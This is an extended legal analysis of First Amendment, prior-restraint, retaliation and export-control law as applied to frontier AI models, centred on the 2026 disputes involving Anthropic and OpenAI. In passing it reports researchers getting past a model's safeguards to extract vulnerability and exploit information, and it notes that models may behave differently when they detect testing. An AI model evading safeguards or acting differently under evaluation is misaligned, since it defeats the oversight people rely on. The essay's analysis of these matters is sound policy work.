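The idea that code is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court held that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the case never produced a binding appellate precedent.

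In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled for a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

A developer can lose its case even if the court accepts that code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it conveyed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on dangerous AI, found that courts have frequently upheld restrictions on software for this reason.

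Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than code does. Mark and Scher think the Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads number by number. They compare weights to object code, the compiled instructions that a machine runs. They also write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but the 1999 panel left that question open.

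The numerical form of weights does not determine whether they are speech. The Second Circuit observed in *Corley* that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. A stronger objection to treating weights as speech is that nobody chose the individual weights to communicate anything. A developer could answer that the same is true of the data on a film disc, which the First Amendment protects because of the film. On that view, whether weights are protected depends mainly on whether the model's outputs are speech.

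#### Editorial choices

The main authority on editorial choices is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed using its own content standards. A state may not override those standards just to make the mix of views more balanced.

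The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organizations applied this reasoning to Claude in a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic's staff choose the training data, write the principles Claude learns to follow, and decide what it must refuse. FIRE argued that the government cannot make a developer remove those safeguards, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. On this argument, requiring Claude to express ideas that Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech.

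*Moody* only partly supports this. The majority expressly did not consider feeds that respond solely to users' behavior and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurring opinion whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. A trained refusal to discuss nerve agents reflects a deliberate choice by people at the company, but most of a model's answers, such as a correction to a spreadsheet formula, express no view that anyone at the company held.

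A court drew a similar distinction in August 2026, when Judge Davila denied TikTok, Meta, Google and YouTube an injunction against a California law on addictive feeds for minors (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that the ruling protects a platform's decision to block material but not its decision to recommend it. If courts applied the same distinction to AI, they would protect a developer's safeguards more readily than a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The analogy is imperfect, however, because a chatbot writes new text instead of ranking other people's posts.

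The argument from editorial choice is weakest when a model acts without talking to anyone. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude could, in principle, identify a target and launch a weapon on its own. A restriction on that use might reflect Anthropic's values, but the output would be a command to a machine. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit refused full protection to software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because the sellers expected customers to obey the signals mechanically. An AI agent that executes trades or attacks a network is more like that software than a chatbot that explains how markets work is.

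#### Outputs and the users who read them

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first US ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that his conversations with one of its chatbot characters had contributed to his death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It compared conversations with its chatbots to interactions with video game characters and with people on social media, both of which courts have protected.

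Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She thought the company had not explained how chatbots resemble protected media in the ways that matter. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explained. The ruling therefore left open whether the output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's analysis cursory and noted that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

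Users' rights are probably the best basis for protecting a model's outputs, because they do not require a court to treat the model as a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. Mark and Scher reply that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech because someone hears it. They would protect text that a person uses a model to create, without giving the model any rights.

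*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that AI output is speech and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers an AI may give. This argument is persuasive for political subjects. If outputs had no protection, Congress could forbid chatbots to criticize the president, which would be very hard to reconcile with *Lamont*. The argument is less persuasive for a working computer virus, where the government is concerned with what the code will do.

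Later cases have not resolved the question. In March 2026 a federal judge in California denied xAI's request to block a state law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, although the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That case concerns what developers must disclose about themselves rather than limits on model output. In October, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argued in court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

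### TikTok v. Garland

Even if a court treats a model as speech, the government may not have to use the least restrictive means. If its reason for restricting the model is unrelated to the content of the speech, intermediate scrutiny applies, and the government can lawfully take drastic action.

The clearest example is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. TikTok and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before it took effect.

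The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech enough to require First Amendment scrutiny. It then applied intermediate scrutiny because the government had a justification unrelated to content, which was to stop China from collecting sensitive data about Americans. A sale would have removed that danger while leaving every video in place, which helped the government show that it was not trying to suppress particular views.

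TikTok proposed several milder measures, including disclosure requirements, limits on sharing data, and a security agreement that ByteDance had negotiated with the government for years. Without finding that each of these would fail, the justices held that the government has latitude to choose among solutions. Under their ruling, a measure must not be substantially broader than necessary, but it is not unlawful just because a less restrictive one might serve the purpose adequately.

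Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, so he looked more closely at the alternatives. He concluded that warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists. A ban on sending data to China would be hard to enforce, because the software was so large and complex that officials might never detect a violation. The D.C. Circuit had also upheld the law in 2024 after assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The ban might therefore well have survived a requirement to use the least restrictive means, but the Supreme Court did not impose one.

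Under this decision, the government's stated reason for restricting an AI model matters greatly. If the government withdraws a model because a hostile state controls the developer or can copy users' data, the developer could lose even after showing that storing the data in the United States would work fairly well. But the decision gives weaker support for sudden action against an American developer, because Congress acted after years of negotiation and investigation, the law was aimed at foreign control, and ByteDance could keep the app available by selling it. The Court also stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law targeting any other speaker would require a separate inquiry.

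Many AI risks do not fit this distinction. If a government restricts a model because it can explain how to make a pathogen, the government will say that it is regulating a dangerous capability, while the developer will say that the government is restricting information because of its subject. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court took a view like the developer's when it reviewed a law that banned giving expert advice to terrorist groups. It applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because the law, as applied to the people who sued, depended on what they said. The government still won, and it did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that preventing AI-assisted biological weapons could count as a compelling interest, while the risk of losing control of an AI system might seem too abstract to some judges.

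If strict scrutiny applied, a government with a compelling interest would still have to justify its means. For example, a government that withdrew a whole model because of its answers about pathogens would have to show why blocking those answers was not enough.

### Approval before release

A prior restraint is an order or permit system that stops expression before it happens. US courts distrust prior restraints more than later punishment, because the public never sees what the government has suppressed. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to justify stopping it.

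Judges have rarely found this standard met. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a district judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same demanding standard if the government classifies AI research and forbids its publication. They are more optimistic about a rule requiring approval before release, provided it includes the right procedures.

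Those procedures come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. The state convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without submitting it, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law let the board delay a film for too long and left it to the exhibitor to go to court. The Court required that the censor go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, that any restraint before a judge rules be brief, and that the judge decide promptly. Other cases added that officials need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse permission because they dislike a speaker.

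Suppose Congress required an agency's approval before anyone could release a frontier model, and a court treated the release as protected speech. The outcome would depend on details such as these:

| Safeguard | A rule likely to survive | A rule likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Approval depends on listed tests, such as whether the model helps a novice make a known pathogen | Approval depends on "the public interest" |
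| A short deadline | The agency decides within a fixed number of days | The clock restarts whenever the agency asks for more information |
| Prompt court review | A judge rules within weeks | The model stays unreleased during a year of ordinary litigation |
| Burden of proof | The agency must prove that the model is dangerous | The developer must prove that it is safe |

The burden of proof would be the hardest requirement for AI licensing to meet. Most proposals resemble drug approval, in which the company must demonstrate safety, but *Freedman* requires the government to go to court and bear the burden of proof. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion did not require this of the city, because the city was not judging individual films and a business that needs a license to operate has a strong reason to sue. The second reason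 applies at least as strongly to a frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake.

The government could also argue that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the *Freedman* procedures, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed adequate standards that a court could review. An agency would have a good argument under *Thomas* if it tested only whether a model could break into computers or copy itself to another server, but not if it read the model's answers on vaccines or elections.

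Deadlines can conflict with safety. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court interpreted a customs law to require the government to start a case over allegedly obscene pictures within 14 days and get a decision within 60. Evaluators might need longer to understand a new model, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. But 60 days is a large part of the time a frontier model leads the market.

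An agency that runs out of time should not be able to block the release by staying silent, because that would recreate the problem in *Freedman*. Automatic approval would be dangerous too, especially if the developer then published the weights. A better rule would let the agency ask a judge for a short extension if it had specific evidence of danger. The rule could also give the agency more time to review the publication of weights than to review access through the developer's own servers.

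These safeguards apply most clearly to a mandatory permit. The current US framework for pre-release review is nominally voluntary, so a developer would first have to show that it could not realistically refuse.

### Retaliation

A retaliation claim depends on why officials acted, not on how well the measure fits its purpose. Ending a contract can violate the First Amendment if officials did it to punish speech, and a much harsher measure can survive a retaliation claim if they had a different reason for it. The developer also doesn't have to prove that code, weights or outputs are speech. Anthropic based its claim on its statements about how the military should use AI, and both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected its advocacy.

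#### The California finding

In the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it lawfully could have.

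The government first argued that statements connected with contract talks are not protected. Judge Lin rejected this because a contract dispute can raise matters of great public importance, as the Supreme Court recognized for public-sector union bargaining in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). She found direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's announcement, which condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in a memorandum in which Under Secretary Michael wrote that the risk had "escalated" to a supply chain risk mainly because Anthropic was using the talks for public relations and becoming more hostile in the press.

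The government's better argument was that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had refused the contract term in silence. Judge Lin gave several reasons for rejecting it:

- Officials had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years and praised its work.
- Nobody in the record called the company untrustworthy until the dispute became public.
- The government told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights, so accepting the term would not have removed its concern.
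- Michael continued to negotiate after the designation, which suggested that the government could tolerate Anthropic's private position but not its public criticism.

The last reason is less convincing than the others. The government might have kept negotiating because a signed contract would have solved the problem.

The government also asked for a more lenient test, the *Pickering* balance. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but held that judges must weigh a public employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Court extended this balance to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case brought by a trash hauler who had criticized the county that hired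 him.

Judge Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the wider bans on Anthropic were an exercise of sovereign power and went far beyond managing the government's own contracts. The government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering*'s lenient test does not cover measures outside contract management.

The judge then applied the balancing test anyway and found that it favored Anthropic. The company was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern, and the government had not shown a security interest that outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. The ban covered agencies with no national security role, as well as business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security. She concluded that no reasonable factfinder could consider the measures a "reasonable and effective"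 way to protect national security.

The severity of a measure can matter in a retaliation case, even though the government has no general duty to choose the mildest option. If the government ignores an obvious milder option and does something much harsher, a judge may infer that it wanted to punish someone.

#### The D.C. Circuit's finding

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the exclusion was serious enough to support a retaliation claim but found no causal link to Anthropic's speech. In its view, the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quoted the majority's main evidence, the timeline. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department awarded it a large contract in 2025. When Amodei published a long essay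 in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" term on February 26.

The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. It noted that his post also described the dispute as a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated the demand for unrestricted access. Judge Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question.

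The timeline is good evidence that general advocacy for AI safety did not provoke the Department. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's criticism of the Department itself, which became prominent only in the last weeks before the exclusion. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized the demand, so the timing alone cannot show which caused the reaction. Michael's memorandum is also difficult to reconcile with the majority's explanation, because he had no need to cite the company's public relations if the refusal was the whole reason.

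The two findings are partly compatible. Refusing the term is a plausible reason for the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit, but it does not explain the wider bans that Judge Lin reviewed.

The D.C. Circuit's approach carries a risk for other developers. If refusing a contract term is not speech, an official who wants to punish a critic can demand a term the critic is certain to refuse, then cite the refusal. The critic would have to prove that the demand was a pretext, and a court that discounts officials' public statements would set aside some of the best available evidence. In California, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

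## Export controls, informal pressure and limited court review

The Department of War's designations kept Claude out of government work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for everyone. Congress has largely exempted that law from ordinary court review. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the release of a new model at the government's request, so there was no order for a court to review.

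### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests.

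In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

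The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Separating users by nationality would have been difficult even with more time, because many people use a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew Anthropic would have to cut off everyone and used export controls to make that happen.

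Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood the concern to be that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was and what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do the same things.

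The ban lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he told the company that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

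Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises partly continued existing work, since Anthropic had let government partners test its models for nearly two years. Still, Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether to let the company's best models back on the market.

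### A license requirement for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company alone to get a license for something it could previously export without one.

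The Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the June letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter did not fit well with the rules it cited. One of them, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country without saying what military-intelligence use he feared. The government could defend this breadth by pointing out that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account while posing as a Canadian, but the officer could also pose as an American, and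 the order did not restrict Americans.

The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817, which covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. That section allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required", and provides for an interagency process and public notice. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and whether the Department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later testified that the Department's letter had not gone through interagency review and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

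### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls. A user in France sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives a copy of the model's weights. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on whether the law covers the weights, the answers or access to the model.

Export law fits the model's weights best, because anyone who has them can run the model. Ordinary users never receive the weights, but some of Anthropic's foreign employees work with them directly. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to those employees, although Rozenshtein notes that they may include researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

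Some answers might also count as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify, but a cooking recipe would not. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

Access is the most doubtful basis, though the government needed it for a general ban. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. *Harvard Law Review*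 compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is possible but laborious. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though source code can be reconstructed from it.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. This is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt about what existing law covers. But together with BIS's earlier statements, it makes the argument against the general ban stronger than the argument for it.

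### What a court can still review

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a developer may not win in court even if it has the better reading of the statute. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. A company therefore cannot bring an ordinary claim that an export order was arbitrary and capricious, nor can it use 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), under which Anthropic won against nine agencies in California.

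The Export Control Reform Act contains something like a necessity test. Under its statement of policy, in § 4811, the United States should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to serve certain security and foreign policy aims, and only after considering the effect on the economy. But because ordinary judicial review is unavailable, a company has no straightforward way to enforce this test.

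A company can still argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside the powers Congress granted, but this is very hard to prove. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that an agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and that an arguable legal error is not enough. The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar standard to export controls in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). A Chinese textile company argued that the Act did not let the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged human rights abuses, and the court refused to suspend the listing. The argument that using a hosted model is not an export may be right and still not meet this standard. A better claim would be that the Department skipped a process that § 4817 requires, if a court agreed that the requirement applied to this letter.

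Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a former CIA employee could bring constitutional claims over his dismissal even though the statute ruled out ordinary judicial review. Anthropic could have argued that it had a right to see the unclassified evidence before the order took effect, a right the D.C. Circuit recognized in *Ralls* and *Hesai*. It could also have claimed retaliation, citing Secretary Hegseth's public celebration of the order and reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But Hegseth did not run the Commerce Department, so his comments are weaker evidence here than in the procurement case.

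Finally, a developer could ignore the letter and challenge its legality when the government tried to punish it. Willful violations of the Act carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would try this.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said its platform depended on Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Lutnick lifted the controls. Courts usually dismiss a case when the disputed order is no longer in effect, unless the government is likely to do the same thing again. A withdrawal of a few weeks can therefore seriously harm a developer and end before any judge rules on the order.

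### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

Two recent lines of Supreme Court cases have made judges less willing to accept agencies' claims to power, but neither applies neatly to export controls.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. This would help a developer argue that "export" does not include answering a foreigner's prompt. However, the Court based its decision on the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which § 4821 makes inapplicable. A judge hearing an *ultra vires* claim also has to ask whether the Commerce Department clearly broke the law, not just whether its reading was the best one. *Loper Bright* would be more helpful to a developer facing prosecution, because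 the court would have to interpret the law to decide whether the developer broke it.

The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. A power to decide which AI models the public may use would seem to qualify, and Congress has never clearly granted it. The government could answer that Lutnick restricted two products of one company for 18 days, under a statute meant to give officials flexibility on national security.

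The justices disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security and foreign affairs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it in those areas. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that an emergency powers statute did not authorize the president's tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. A developer would also have to fit the doctrine into an *ultra vires* claim, which requires showing that the government violated a clear prohibition, not just that it lacked clear authorization.

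These cases may matter more for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government few ways to regulate such models. Export letters are also poorly suited to regulating them, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

### Milder measures the government could have used

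No US court had to decide whether the withdrawal was proportionate, but the four-step test is useful for judging it. Keeping cyberattack tools away from hostile states is clearly a legitimate aim.

Suitability is less certain. Anthropic found that several older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline, and the government had the same problem as the UK Treasury in *Bank Mellat*, where the Treasury shut out one bank while comparable banks stayed open. But the Amazon researchers' examples may not have shown everything the technique could do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials could reasonably worry that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger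 one. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities.

On necessity, there were at least five milder options.

| Milder measure | What it would have preserved | Evidence that it was adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model until Anthropic fixed the weakness | Fable 5 for other work | Tests showing that the technique no longer reached Fable 5 |
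| Improving the classifier while the model stayed available | Nearly all uses | Outside testers' failure to get through with the technique or variations on it |
| Blocking accounts linked to the countries named in § 744.22 | Access for most of the world | Data on how often users evade location and identity checks |
| Leaving Mythos 5 with its existing partners | Defensive security work | Partners' records of who used the model and for what |
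| A suspension with a fixed end date | Some certainty for customers | A realistic estimate of how long the repair would take |

The classifier is the strongest example, because Anthropic built it within weeks and the government then lifted the ban. But the 99 percent figure covers only the reported technique. A determined attacker would try others, so an official would also need to know how the safeguards performed against new attempts. Anthropic reports that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That would count heavily against the ban, though it is the company's account of the testers' views. If Anthropic refused to repair the model when officials asked, as Sacks says, the repair was not available on June 12 without compulsion. Officials could still have ordered the repair, if they had the power, or threatened a ban unless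 Anthropic completed it by a certain date.

The order is hardest to justify for Mythos 5, because the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by limiting who could use it. The government effectively conceded this when it let approved organizations have Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. It may also have been concerned about foreigners at some partner organizations, but that would have justified only removing particular users.

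The answer also depends on how the government defines its aim. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If the aim was to gain time for that work, only delay would fully achieve it, and a better classifier would partly achieve it. This justification is more respectable than the one officials gave in public about Anthropic's refusal, but Lutnick put neither in the letter.

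Anthropic has since proposed scoring safeguard failures by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. Developers have an obvious interest in the scores, but an official who had answered these four questions in writing on June 12 would have had most of what a necessity test requires.

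On fair balance, the ban interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it took a defensive tool from the security teams that used Mythos 5. That was a heavy burden for no benefit if the technique offered attackers nothing new, but 18 days without a new model was a small burden if the technique could have led to an attack on a hospital network or a power grid. The public evidence favors the view that the technique offered nothing new, but the government has not published its own evidence.

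### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set out a much gentler approach. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

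The 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, so they do not limit how long the government can delay a public release. The order does not say who qualifies as a trusted partner, when everyone else may have access, or what happens if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days. The developer could apparently go ahead, but Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that the developer would know it might face legal and financial retaliation.

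Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly in June. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such limited releases should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch. Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to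 frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the administration gives approvals.

### Persuasion and coercion

The government may ask a company to do something and argue forcefully for it, but it may not use threats to make the company suppress speech that the government itself could not lawfully suppress.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that informal government pressure can be an unconstitutional prior restraint. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court rejected the state's argument that he had cooperated freely, because people do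 not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats", and it found that the scheme lacked the safeguards a prior restraint requires.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. They considered the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

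These considerations point in different directions for GPT-5.6:

- **Words and tone:** OpenAI described a request, and the executive order calls the process voluntary. No explicit threat to OpenAI is public.
- **Power:** The Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a model off the market overnight.
- **Perception:** OpenAI accepted a limit that it openly disliked. However, it already restricted access to its cybersecurity model, and one of its executives had said that the company wanted mandatory evaluations for advanced systems.
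- **Consequences:** Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow the June order.

Kessler's statement is the best evidence of coercion, because an official with power over developers linked a supposedly voluntary process to a penalty. It came after OpenAI had agreed to the limited release, so it does little to explain OpenAI's reasons in June. But the next developer to receive a request will know about the statement when deciding whether to comply.

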